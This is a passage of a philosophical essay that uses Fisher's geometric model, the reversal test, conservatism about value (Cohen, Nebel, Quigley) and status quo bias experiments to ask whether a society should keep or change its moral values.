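| 1 | 0.5% | 99% | 25% | 50% |

Having many values makes such a difference because a random step in 26 dimensions is usually almost at right angles to the line that leads to the reflective values. A fairly lucky step of length 0.5 covers about 0.1 toward the reflective values and 0.49 sideways. The squared distance then rises from 1 to about 1.05, so even this step leaves the judge slightly further away.

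*Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) restates Fisher's conclusion that harmful mutations always outnumber beneficial ones in this model, and that the chance of improvement comes close to one half only when the steps are very small. Fisher inferred that complex adaptations must arise through small mutations. Later biologists qualified this, because small improvements often disappear by chance before they spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most. A slight improvement in the morals of one town may also disappear by chance before it spreads.

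Bostrom and Ord expected at least one of two opposite changes to help in most cases, because few positions are local optima. The columns on opposite steps show that this is true for small steps, even with 26 values. But if a change moves many values at once by a noticeable amount, someone who rejects both it and its opposite will usually be right, even though her present values are far from the best ones. The reversal test is therefore much better at exposing bias about a single value, such as concern for animals, than about a whole way of life.

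### Mixing progress with drift

Values need not change purely at random. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Perplexed thought that drift had played a big part in producing present values, through accidents of evolution and of which cultures succeeded. jimrandomh replied that a mixture of progress and drift is still a net improvement, unless something special about the starting point makes drift harmful. Perplexed agreed, but mentioned the worry that unless people suppress drift completely, it can eventually reverse their goals.

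We can check these claims with the same geometry. On average, the lucky and unlucky parts of a random step cancel, and the squared distance grows by r². This is true for any number of values and any starting point, so drift by itself does not require a special starting point to be harmful.

If the values also take a guided step of length *m* straight towards the reflective values, the average squared distance after both steps is (d − m)² + r². This is less than d² only if r² is less than m(2d − m). With *d* = 1 and *m* = 0.1, the two steps together are an improvement as long as the random step is shorter than about 0.44, which is more than four times the length of the guided step. The net gain that jimrandomh assumed therefore depends on how much drift there is.

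The largest tolerable random step also depends on *d*, the remaining distance to the standard. With the same guided step of 0.1, it falls from 0.44 at *d* = 1 to 0.3 at *d* = 0.5 and 0.1 at *d* = 0.1. People with better values therefore have more to lose from drift, and the special starting point that jimrandomh mentioned is one close to the standard.

If each generation takes one guided step and one random step, the average distance eventually settles near (r² + m²)/(2m), where the two effects balance. With guided steps of m = 0.1 and random steps of r = 0.3, this is 0.5, so a society that started at a distance of 1 would get about halfway to its reflective values and then stay near there. With random steps of 0.5, the balance point is 1.3, and the same society would gradually move further away from those values.

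Perplexed's worry is justified when there is no guided change. Random steps of 0.1 per generation then increase the typical distance from 1 to 1.4 after 100 generations and to 2 after 300, and nothing counteracts this drift. Steady guidance keeps the distance limited, even if nobody suppresses the drift.

These figures give some support to stopping all change, but only when drift is strong. In the society that takes random steps of 0.5, freezing values at a distance of 1 would be better than letting the mixture continue. In the society that takes random steps of 0.3, freezing them there would permanently give up half of the available improvement. In both societies, reducing the drift while keeping the guidance would be better than either option. Which kind of society people live in is a historical question.

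Inaccurate guidance can still be useful. Suppose a society tries to move towards its reflective values but misses the right direction by 60 degrees. The step still brings it closer to those values if it is shorter than *d*, the society's starting distance from them. In 26 dimensions, fewer than one random step in a hundred is within 60 degrees of the right direction. People who argue, gather evidence and listen to those whom a practice harms may therefore do much better than chance, even if they get a good deal wrong.

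### Unequal values, connected values and unknown distances

The distance *d* treats all errors alike, so an error of 0.2 about honour counts as much as an error of 0.2 about strangers, and few people would agree with that. Suppose only three of the 26 values matter to the judge, and her errors on those three put her at a distance of 1. Most of a random step would then change values she does not care about, and a step of 0.5 would help about 46% of the time instead of 10%.

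Values also tend to change together. A society that becomes kinder to foreigners may become kinder to animals for the same reasons. Similarly, most mutations affect several biological traits at once, so, as *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* points out, different traits do not evolve independently. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher’s Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, warn against reading *n* as a literal count of traits. They estimated it at about 9 from the hatching rates of hybrid sunfish, which have more than nine traits. If 26 moral values likewise behaved like nine independent ones, a random step of 0.5 would help about 24% of the time.

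*The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* describes a version of Fisher's model in which a mutation can affect only some traits. A change in values could likewise be confined to a few weights, but if the judge has no idea in which direction her errors lie, a step that changes three weights is no more likely to help than an equally long step that changes all 26. Her chances improve when she knows which values are wrong. If she knew that her only error was in the weight she gives to animals, raising or lowering that weight at random would help half the time, provided the change was not too large.

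She is also unlikely to know how far she is from her reflective values. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* similarly attributes the limited practical appeal of Fisher's approach to the fact that people usually do not know the distance to an optimum. The case against purely random change holds anyway, because the chance that such a change helps is below half at any distance. With 26 values, a step of 0.5 helps less than 1% of the time if *d* is 0.5, 26% if it is 2, and 40% if it is 5. Someone who thinks present values are dreadful should therefore worry less about drift than someone who thinks they are nearly right. A helot, for example, had less reason than a modern Dane to fear a random change in the values of the people around him.

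*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* notes that Fisher's model also has only one best combination of traits. But people might, on reflection, approve of several different ways of life, some better than others. A society that always took the next small improvement could then settle on one of the worse ones, because every small change from there would make things worse. People who defended that position could pass Bostrom and Ord's test even though a very different way of life would be much better.

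### How quickly worth falls with distance

Distance matters only because futures shaped by worse values are worse, and people disagree about how quickly they get worse. Schneemann and colleagues describe a number *k* that determines whether an organism's fitness falls gradually with distance from the optimum, or stays high across a plateau and then drops steeply. The next table adapts their formula to values. A future whose values are at distance *D* from the standard is worth exp(−(D/s)^k) times as much as the best one, where *s* sets the width of the peak. The random and guided steps both have length 0.5. The table uses a typical random step, which increases the distance from 1 to about 1.12.

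| Shape of the peak | Present values | After a random step | After a guided step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau (*k* = 8, *s* = 2) | 99.6% | 99.1% | almost 100% |
| Gradual slope (*k* = 2, *s* = 2) | 78% | 73% | 94% |
| Narrow peak (*k* = 2, *s* = 0.3) | 0.0015% | 0.0001% | 6% |

In the plateau case, neither random nor guided change makes much difference. In the narrow-peak case, present values achieve almost none of what is possible, and guided change is thousands of times more valuable than preserving them. So the belief that good values lie in a narrow range gives people a reason to preserve present values only if they think those values are already in it.

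Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the view that value is fragile, argued that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. *Complexity of value* illustrates the idea with a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90% similar to their friend. Similarly, a civilisation that kept every human value except the love of novelty might replay one excellent experience for ever.

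This seems to conflict with the budget example, in which a judge who gives animals a weight of 0.3 thinks a society at 0.4 is only 2% worse than her own. But under the formula in that example, A^0.3 × P^0.7, losing a value altogether is far worse than giving it somewhat the wrong weight. She gives a society that spends 1% of its budget on animals a score of 0.249, nearly half the best possible, and one that spends nothing on them a score of zero. The telephone number and the endless replay are both examples of losing something altogether.

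Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) develop a similar idea in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and they argue that few futures would be mostly great unless people aimed for that. In one of their models, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of that 0.48. A future can do well on happiness, freedom and fairness and still lose most of its value because it does badly on one other factor.

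The toy model builds in the fragility by multiplying the factors. If one averaged them instead, a low score on one factor could reduce the total by at most a fifth. Moorhouse and MacAskill's more persuasive evidence is that people with so many different moral outlooks already see a disastrous flaw in the present world. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery each year, and an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These people cannot all be right about everything, but if any of them is right, a society can make a huge moral error while most of its members feel that life is fairly normal.

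Critics of the fragility view reply that values are seldom so exact. What a person cares about varies with her mood and situation, so her values are more like a cloud than a point, and two people's clouds can overlap. Fisher's geometry weakens this reply somewhat, because when there are many values, clouds whose centres differ slightly on each one may hardly overlap. A better argument is that people with different values often want the same things in practice, as a society that gives somewhat too much or too little weight to honour still needs hospitals.

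How long such agreement lasts may depend on how much power people have. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three theories of what makes a life go well. The first counts pleasant experience, the second getting what one wants, and the third also includes things like knowledge and friendship. At present, giving people money, education and health care is good under all three. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories. It might create beings that felt constant bliss but had no friends and knew nothing. Their lives might be ideal under the first theory and nearly worthless under the third. Small differences in values may therefore do little harm for centuries but a great deal later.

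Even so, futures outside a narrow target need not be bleak. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by the gambles that a moral view would accept. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if the view would trade it for a gamble with even odds of the best future or extinction. They describe a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace and with nature restored, and argue that on many views it would still be worth less than half as much as the best future. Many readers would refuse to gamble with such a world. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* includes a warning not to think of such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might also achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

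If value is fragile enough that the peak is very narrow, and present values are far from that peak, random drift usually makes the future worse but can still raise its average worth. With 26 values, *d* = 1, *k* = 2 and *s* = 0.2, a random step of 0.1 does harm about 60% of the time, yet it raises average worth by about 25%, because helpful steps multiply worth by more than harmful ones divide it. The gain is minute, since the starting worth is only about one part in 70 billion of the worth at the peak. But for the same reason, anyone who accepts these numbers can't object that drift destroys a great deal of value.

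Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society that kept the values of the early 21st century might miss vast amounts of progress, while one that let its values drift might end up with values that are worth nothing. The budget formula suggests a compromise for people who fear losing something irreplaceable. They could try to keep giving some weight to every value that might survive reflection, though not necessarily as much as it has now. This would leave plenty of room for guided change, and a later generation that found it had neglected a value could still give that value more weight.

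## Reasons for keeping present values that could meet the burden of proof

Someone who opposes changing something in either direction needs to explain why, and Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons that an opponent of higher intelligence might give. Evolution may already have found the best level of intelligence. Moving to another level may be too burdensome or too dangerous, and it may not benefit people who will exist anyway. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these reasons justifies opposing higher intelligence. Some of them are stronger as reasons for keeping a society's values.

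### Values that have lasted a long time

A defender of present values can argue that selection has shaped them, as it has shaped the human heart. The average heart is probably about the right size for the average body, because people with much bigger or smaller hearts would have left fewer descendants. Similarly, societies whose members broke every promise or neglected their children would have collapsed, lost wars or copied more successful neighbours. On this view, the values that remain have survived thousands of years of such tests, and a generation that hopes to improve on them by argument may overestimate its ability to do so.

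Bostrom and Ord point out several weaknesses in this argument as applied to human biology, and each also applies to culture. A useful trait can become harmful when circumstances change. A sweet tooth helped people when rich food was scarce but harms them now that such food is plentiful. Similarly, a readiness to avenge insults may protect a herdsman who has no police to call, but it gets people killed in a city with courts. A trait can also become easier to sustain. A large brain needs a lot of food, which mattered more on the savanna than it does near a supermarket. Caring about strangers was likewise harder for a village on the edge of famine than it is for a rich country.

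Evolution can also miss good solutions. Some traits help only when fully developed, so natural selection may never produce them step by step, whereas an engineer can start from the goal and work backwards. Willingness to disarm may be similar, because it would be excellent if every country had it but might ruin the first country to acquire it alone.

The most serious weakness is that selection favours whatever spreads. As Bostrom and Ord note, cruelty and plunder may have helped some of our ancestors to reproduce, but they are disastrous for human welfare. If a society enslaved its captives, grew rich and conquered neighbours who refused to do the same, its values would spread, but that would not show they were good.

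Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that because evolution and social pressures are largely blind, the natural level of a human capacity is unlikely to be the best one relative to our values, though it isn't simply random. They conclude that people have a prima facie reason to raise or lower it. With values, the same blind processes produced both the values being judged and the standard used to judge them. The argument therefore has force only if people judge by their reflective values, since a process blind to those would have produced values that match them only by luck.

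Even where it works, the argument from survival favours old values over new ones. Equality between men and women and concern for farm animals are among the values many people most want to keep, but they became widespread only in the last few generations. Selection has had little time to act on them, and its effect is smaller still if the economist Robin Hanson is right that cultural selection has weakened. A traditionalist in 1700 could have used the argument better than a liberal can today. Selection also needs variety among societies, so if people everywhere fixed their values out of respect for this process, they would end it.

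The argument justifies some caution about dropping a value, such as gratitude, that many unconnected societies have kept for centuries, when nobody is sure what it does for them.

### The cost of changing

Bostrom and Ord suggest that the United States may be right to keep its customary units because switching could cost more than it is worth, even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. One can make this argument without claiming that miles are the best unit.

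Changing values may be disruptive in a similar way. Marriages, contracts, inheritance laws and charities depend on rough agreement about what people owe one another. If half of a society came to rank family honour above personal happiness while the other half did the reverse, the two halves would find it harder to trust each other or agree on laws.

This is a reason for people to share values, though, and many different sets of values would work if people shared them. Bostrom and Ord also note that transition costs occur once, while the benefits last. Suppose a society lost a year's worth of everything good about it by changing its values, but each later year was 1% better. It would recover its losses in a century and gain from then on. A slow change may involve much smaller losses. The people of 2400 will not have to give up our values, because they will have grown up with their own. Transition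 costs are therefore a stronger reason to avoid fast change than to avoid large change.

A thought experiment by Nebel helps show whether transition costs are someone's real reason for keeping a present value. A genie offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. He will reverse the road signs and give every driver vivid memories of driving on that side. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. A similar genie could offer to raise the average weight people give to animals' interests from 0.3 to 0.4 overnight, and adjust laws, menus and memories to match. Many people would probably still refuse, and they would need a reason other than transition costs.

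### Changes that nobody could undo

When a society does not know whether a change would bring a small gain or a disaster, it can be sensible to stay put, even if the present position is not the best. Bostrom and Ord accept this when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They deny that uncertainty alone favours the status quo, because results may also turn out better than expected, and people find the bad possibilities easier to picture. A change may also make other disasters less likely. For example, people who cared more about later generations might take fewer risks with nuclear weapons.

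The argument from risk is stronger for values than for intelligence. Random changes usually do harm, and a change in values may also remove the wish to reverse it. People who fall ill on a new diet can go back to the old one because they still want to be healthy. But by the time the average weight on animals had reached 0.4, most of the voters who had waited thought 0.4 about right. If the change was a mistake, it had made them worse at recognising it.

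This supports keeping change reversible, which is different from keeping values fixed. Take the earlier example of a change in an unknown direction, which has an even chance of reducing harm by 0.03 or increasing it by 0.05. If people could find out which had happened and undo a bad result, they would keep the gain half the time and lose nothing otherwise. This would reduce harm by 0.015 on average, minus any harm from the trial itself, whereas refusing every change would not reduce it at all. Lock-in, which would fix one set of values for a very long time, would be as hard to undo as any change and would give up all such gains.

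People can undo a change in values only if some of them can still see what was wrong with it, and if everyone's values shifted together, nobody would be left to object. People therefore have reason to let values change in one place before another, to write down why earlier generations held the values they did, and to leave dissenting communities alone.

### People who are already here

On some ethical views, people ought to benefit those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone does, but have no general reason to create extra people whose lives would be good. Someone who holds such a view may see no reason to make room for the admirable but unfamiliar values of 2400. She may still want to protect the hopes of living people, who expected somebody to go on caring about the charities they founded and the faith in which they raised their children.

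Which people exist in 2400 depends on who has children with whom before then, so different choices in the meantime would lead to almost entirely different people. If the good lives people would lead under new values give a defender of present values no reason to allow change, then the good lives others would lead under present values give her no reason to prevent it. Her only remaining reason is the hopes of people alive now, and philosophers disagree about whether events after a person's death can be bad for that person. Some people alive now are also reformers, who hope for different values.

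Bostrom and Ord observe that living people might gain from a cleverer younger generation, which could invent more cures and better support them in old age. They might gain at least as much from a kinder one. Bostrom and Ord concede that radically changing an adult's mind could be bad for her, because it might in effect replace her with someone else, though children change a great deal as they grow up and nobody regrets it. But much of the change in values between now and 2400 will happen as new generations replace old ones, which doesn't require anyone to change so radically.

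### An incomplete list

Bostrom and Ord wrote that they knew of no other arguments in the literature that could meet the burden of proof. Clarke argues that they overlooked a way to meet it, and that their version of the test needs modifying.

Bostrom and Ord's own paper illustrates his complaint that the burden needs clarifying. They write that people who reject both changes must explain why "our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". The American who wants to keep miles doesn't explain this. He admits that kilometres would be better but says that the switch is not worth the trouble, and Bostrom and Ord accept that kind of answer. The burden must then be lighter than their wording suggests. People who reject both changes need a good reason to keep the present position, whether or not it is the best one.

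If that is the burden of proof, someone who thinks present values are mediocre can still meet it. She might say that a preference for the present needs no more justification than a taste for coffee, or that valuable things have a claim to be kept simply because they already exist. Nebel examines both replies.

### Preferring the present without a further reason

Nebel calls a theory of rational preference subjective if it holds that people have reason to prefer something only when preferring it would help fulfil another of their preferences. Hume's remark that one can rationally prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger belongs to this tradition. Many economists accept a theory of this kind and also think status quo bias is irrational, but Nebel argues that these views are inconsistent.

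Subjectivists might say that people would lose the bias if they were fully informed and thought clearly. Some would, such as a man who stays in a badly paid job because he doesn't know what other jobs are like. But the bias also appears when people seem to have all the relevant information about the alternatives. Subjectivists could add a rule that ideal judges must ignore which option is the status quo, but Nebel replies that this assumes what it was supposed to show. John Rawls, whose theory of justice has people choose principles without knowing their own talents, recognised that calling those talents irrelevant is a substantive moral claim.

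This reply also affects reflective values. If people were still fond of what already exists after reflection, that fondness would be part of the standard others hoped to use to criticise it.

The subjectivist also objects that the bias is arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. His preference seems irrational because Tuesdays have nothing to do with pain. Whether something exists now may be equally irrelevant.

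Nebel considers the idea that a distinction is arbitrary if it divides the world in an unnatural way, as the invented colour "grue" does by applying to green things observed before the year 3000 and blue things observed after it. "Now" resembles "I", which is not strange in that way, and people can rationally prefer something because it is better for them. But a preference needs more than a natural distinction to be sensible. Negative electric charge is as natural a property as any, yet a woman whose greatest aim in life was to count negatively charged particles would seem to have an arbitrary aim. To explain why, Nebel thinks, we have to say that nothing about the particles gives her a reason to count them, and a subjectivist doesn't believe in reasons of that kind.

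Another version of the charge is that the status quo arose by accident. Nebel concludes that the origin of a practice does not settle whether people now have reason to keep it. The first lawmakers to regulate traffic may have chosen a side arbitrarily. If they had instead acted on a superstition about left-handed people, they would have had a motive, but the case for driving on the left today would be no better. The commenter jimrandomh's test for accidental values therefore depends heavily on its other condition, that societies without the value would reject it after hearing it explained.

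These replies would protect a Spartan's preferences as well as anyone else's, but they protect only preferences. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with ethical judgements, which should be sound and not just report what someone likes. On a subjective theory, a woman who would like the future to resemble the present doesn't have to justify that preference, but she still has to explain why if she says the future would be *better* for resembling the present.

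### Cohen's case for existing things

In the essay "Rescuing Conservatism", the political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason that other people could share. He argued that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with things of equal or somewhat greater value. Cohen thought that anyone who happily destroyed a fine statue to make a slightly better one would be treating the first statue as a mere container for beauty, and so failing to value the statue itself.

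Some things matter only as containers of value. Nobody has reason to regret swapping one $10 bill for another, as Nebel (2022) points out in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. In his earlier paper, Nebel illustrates the opposite extreme with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. Job still has reason to wish that the first children had lived. Cohen claims that works of art, institutions and traditions are more like the children than the banknotes.

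Cohen's essay contains two other lines of thought, which Quigley (2024) tries to join to the first in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*. One is that people become attached to things with no special worth, as Cohen did to an old pencil eraser. The other is that a good life involves accepting some things as given. Cohen called the attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane.

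Nebel uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Raising human intelligence might damage existing ways of life or a culture's picture of itself, and so might lowering it. People would then have a reason to reject both changes, but only because those ways of life already exist. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss. The same answer can be given for values, and it may fit them better, because a way of life consists partly of what people care about.

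Conservatism about value is easy to misapply. Suppose a conservative gives anything that already exists a 5% bonus in value, and so refuses a change that would make her society 2% better. If she refuses twenty such changes one after another, she misses an improvement of about 49%, far more than her principle requires her to give up. She ought to consider the whole series and accept it. The principle can justify refusing small improvements considered one at a time, but it gives little support to refusing large ones or ignoring the combined effect of small ones.

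The principle also protects only what is valuable. Nebel accepts that injustice and harm are not worth preserving, and that they usually matter more than preserving the good things connected to them, as slavery was to the pyramids in one of Cohen's examples. Using the principle to defend present values therefore requires knowing which of them are good, which was one of the things in doubt.

### Keeping what people value, and keeping people's valuing

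Cohen's examples mostly concern things that people value. Anyone who uses his argument to defend preserving values has to extend it from those things to the valuing itself, because either can survive without the other. A society might maintain every opera house as a museum after the last opera lover had died, or go on loving opera after losing all the old buildings and scores.

Some things cannot exist unless people care about them, so a reason to preserve them is also a reason to preserve that care. A friendship ends if both friends become indifferent, and a religion does not survive the loss of all its believers. A painting, however, can survive if later people care just enough to maintain it, so an argument for keeping paintings supports only as much concern for art as their upkeep requires.

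Another difficulty is that the attitudes people have today will die with them. Job lost particular people when his children died, but even if people in 2400 care about honesty exactly as we do, their attitudes will be new ones of the same kind. Preserving values therefore requires a conservatism about kinds rather than particular things. Nebel discusses this idea using pleasure. Nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. But if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable, even if they felt better overall. Losing loyalty or the love of music might be regrettable in the same way.

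Like the budget formula, this gives people a reason to keep some of every good kind of valuing, but little reason to keep them in their present proportions.

Later versions of conservatism differ in how much they support keeping present values. Samuel Scheffler argues that people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value, because being attached to something is part of valuing it. He thinks people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. This would explain why many of us cannot warm to the values of the year 2400, without implying that those values are worse than ours. Nebel objects that people also have reason to preserve things nobody is attached to, such as an untouched wilderness.

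In Nebel's own version, we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and its survival is good for it. He thinks people, and perhaps artworks and ecosystems, are worth caring about in this way. The Nazi Party is not, so this version gives us no reason to preserve it even if survival would be good for it. The same applies to pleasure, which matters for the sake of whoever feels it. A taste for honour or comfort seems closer to a pleasure than to a person. If so, this version gives us reason to protect people and cathedrals but not attitudes as such.

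Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's view provides no sweeping objection to enhancement, and may support enhancements that preserve valuable features of human beings. A similar conclusion seems right for values. If people now care too little about forests or dying languages to save them, someone who wants to preserve them should want people's values to change.

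### Whether descendants may favour their own values

Conservatism about value seems to allow contradictory preferences, because people may prefer *x* to *y* when only *x* exists and *y* to *x* when only *y* exists. Nebel borrows a solution from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who make preferences relative to a starting point. People prefer whichever of the two they start from, so nobody holds both preferences at once.

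If today's values and those of 2400 are both good, we have some reason to want ours kept, and our descendants will have the same sort of reason to keep theirs, without either side being mistaken. Similarly, people in 1700 may have had some reason to resist losing whatever was good in their way of life, while people today can be glad of what replaced it.

The entitlement has limits. A woman who has adapted to a domineering husband may come to prefer being dominated. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that such preferences have no authority over what is good for her because they result from status quo bias. Nebel agrees that they have no authority, but his reason is that domination itself gives her reason not to want it. Descendants who had learned to love a tyrant would be in the same position, and their contentment would not make the tyranny good, even if it benefited them.

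Dorsey's harder case is Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and trained herself to prefer the life of a painter. Dorsey holds that which life is better for her cannot depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel thinks this principle is too strong, because everybody accepts that transition costs matter, and those also depend on what is already the case. He allows that once Erin is a painter she has some reason to remain one, though perhaps a weak one if she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all. Descendants who discovered that our values had been better might similarly have some reason to keep their own and possibly a greater reason to change.

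Versions of conservatism differ on how quickly the entitlement passes from one generation to the next. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, turns itself into a Christian rock label and could immediately turn back. Cohen's principle gives some reason to keep the new All Souls, if it has any value, and no reason to restore the old one, which is an odd result for a conservative. Quigley avoids this result by basing conservatism on familiarity, which grows with time and attention and fades slowly after a loss. On his account, people who had just lost a value might have reason to restore it, while their great-grandchildren might have reason to leave things as they are.

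Quigley's account also supports some reformers. He thinks that someone who has spent years designing a dream house can be attached to it before it is built, and that it would be better to build her that house than a slightly superior one she had never imagined. If he is right, people who have spent their lives working towards a gentler society may be attached to its values much as others are attached to present ones.

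Nebel tentatively offers another reason for using the status quo as a starting point, based on the work of the philosopher Larry Temkin. In a very long life, two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of torture milder still. Continuing the comparisons leads to a lifetime of a few extra mosquito bites, which is plainly better than two years of torture. Temkin suspects that "better than" can be circular in this way. If so, there may be no overall ranking of the options, and people could decide only by comparing each one with a baseline, such as the status quo, which is a natural choice. If Nebel is right, people in different centuries start from different baselines, and there may be no neutral ranking to settle a dispute between them.

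### Turning a bias into a theory

A critic may suspect that these reasons only present a prejudice as a principle, since one could defend any bias by citing a reason that exactly matches it. Pugh and colleagues suspected that Cohen's view itself expressed status quo bias. Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his principle, because Bostrom and Ord confined the test to judgements about consequences and his principle was about how to treat valuable things.

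Nebel argues that a principle about how to treat valuable things can also have implications for consequences, since acting rightly may improve an outcome. Suppose a man could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from his mother, who would then drown. Plausibly, things go better overall if he lets the strangers die, partly because he then acts rightly. Nebel accepts that conservatism supports status quo bias, in his neutral sense of the term, and argues that the bias is sometimes rational.

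Nebel can reply that a mere rationalisation would approve of every attachment to the status quo, whereas conservatism about value does not protect banknotes, left-hand traffic or unjust institutions. He doubts that it even supports the Coca-Cola drinkers who rebelled in 1985 when the company replaced the old formula with one that had done better in blind tastings, because the old drink was not valuable for its own sake. Still, he warns that people who accept the principle may give it too much weight and use it to excuse preferences they would have had anyway.

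Quigley discusses a case, devised by the philosopher O'Brien, that removes the personal stake that might be distorting people's intuitions. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The person choosing will live alongside it either way. If the second history still seems better, that is some evidence for a conservatism not based on self-interest. Quigley doubts that such an abstract intuition could explain why ordinary conservative feeling is so strong, and he is not sure that someone who lacked the intuition would be missing anything.

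He also asks whether people should try to get rid of their conservative disposition, even if it is natural and philosophers can describe it accurately. He answers that someone who is always looking for improvements is likely to be miserable. A husband who stood ready to exchange his wife for a similar but slightly better woman would miss much of what marriage offers, because most of the benefit comes from not making the comparison.

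Although this is a good reason for people to be content with much of what they have, it gives them little reason to try to control what people care about in 2400. People are content with the things they themselves live with, and their descendants can be content with values of their own. A generation that tried to fix the values of every later one would also be seeking a good deal of mastery, and anyone who shares Cohen's dislike of that attitude might count their descendants' freedom to differ among the things to accept as given.

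## What experiments and surveys show about judgements of changed values

People can have good reasons for keeping their present values and still want to keep them partly because they already hold them. Experiments had found this status quo bias in many choices about things like investments, coffee mugs and electricity supplies, so Bostrom and Ord suspected that it also influenced ethical judgements. Psychologists have also studied how people think about changes in values, though mostly to answer other questions.

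### Marking one option as the existing one

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, the student has inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose between four investments. In other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and the taxes and fees for switching would be insignificant. Each student saw only one version. If students cared only about risk and return, the great-uncle's choice should not have affected theirs.

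The table shows the percentage of students who chose each investment.

| Investment | When it was the existing one | When none was | When another was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

These percentages come from small groups, some with fewer than 20 students, and only the result for municipal bonds would be surprising if the great-uncle's choice had no effect. The stronger evidence is that the pattern recurred across six questions with two, three or four options each. Of the 66 options, 46 were most popular when they were already in place and least popular when another option was.

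Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with a formula. If a share *N* of people would choose an option when nothing is marked as existing, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the existing one, and about 0.83*N* choose it when another option is. Unpopular options therefore gain the most from being the existing one. An option that would otherwise attract half of the students gets about 59%, and one that would attract a tenth gets about 25%.

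Another question is closer to the reversal test because it involves a scale. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They read about the needs of both and learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet. Their own allocations to the town averaged 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 acre-feet respectively, so the averages differed by about a quarter as much as the previous allocations. If people treated moral weights in the same way, those who believed that society's average weight on animals was 0.5 would name an ideal about 0.05 higher than those who believed it was 0.3. However, the students may have had a sensible reason to be influenced by the previous commissioner's decision, since it is some evidence of what works.

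When Samuelson and Zeckhauser later explained the results, most students accepted that the group had favoured existing options but were slightly sceptical that they would do so themselves. A person's sincere report that she prefers present values on their merits is therefore weak evidence that status quo bias has not influenced her.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four questions from the 1988 study with 311 Americans recruited online and, a year later, with another 316. They published their plans in advance and checked that participants had understood each story. They thought the 1988 groups had been too small, and estimated that the study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. Three of the four results held up. People favoured the existing option when they divided a road-safety budget, chose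 investments or considered a new job, but hardly at all when they chose the colour of a car.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because a buyer can change the colour just by asking the dealer, and she knows exactly what she will get. Someone considering a new job may imagine moving house and making new friends, even if the story mentions neither. Some of the apparent bias may then be ordinary caution about the difficulties and risks of change, which Bostrom and Ord accept as a good reason for keeping things as they are. A person thinking about the values of 2400 can imagine far more difficulties that nobody mentioned.

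The effect in the replication was strongest for the question about the road-safety budget, where participants divided money between safer cars and safer highways. This resembles dividing a budget between people and animals, but both road programmes serve the same end, so participants could disagree about the best split while having the same values.

### Reluctance to give things up

In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) explain much of this behaviour by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In one of their experiments, students who had just received a university mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, took the money once it reached about $3.12. Both groups faced the same choice, but the first thought of it as giving up a mug.

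For small and moderate sums of money, Kahneman and colleagues put the weight of losses at about twice that of gains. This kind of weighting could lead someone to fail the reversal test. Suppose a woman thinks that if society cared more about animals and less about honour, the gain would be worth 10 and the loss 7. If she counts losses double, she compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 14 and rejects the change. She also rejects the opposite change, which offers a gain of 7 for a loss of 10 that she counts as 20. She therefore rejects both changes, even though by her own accounting the first would be an improvement.

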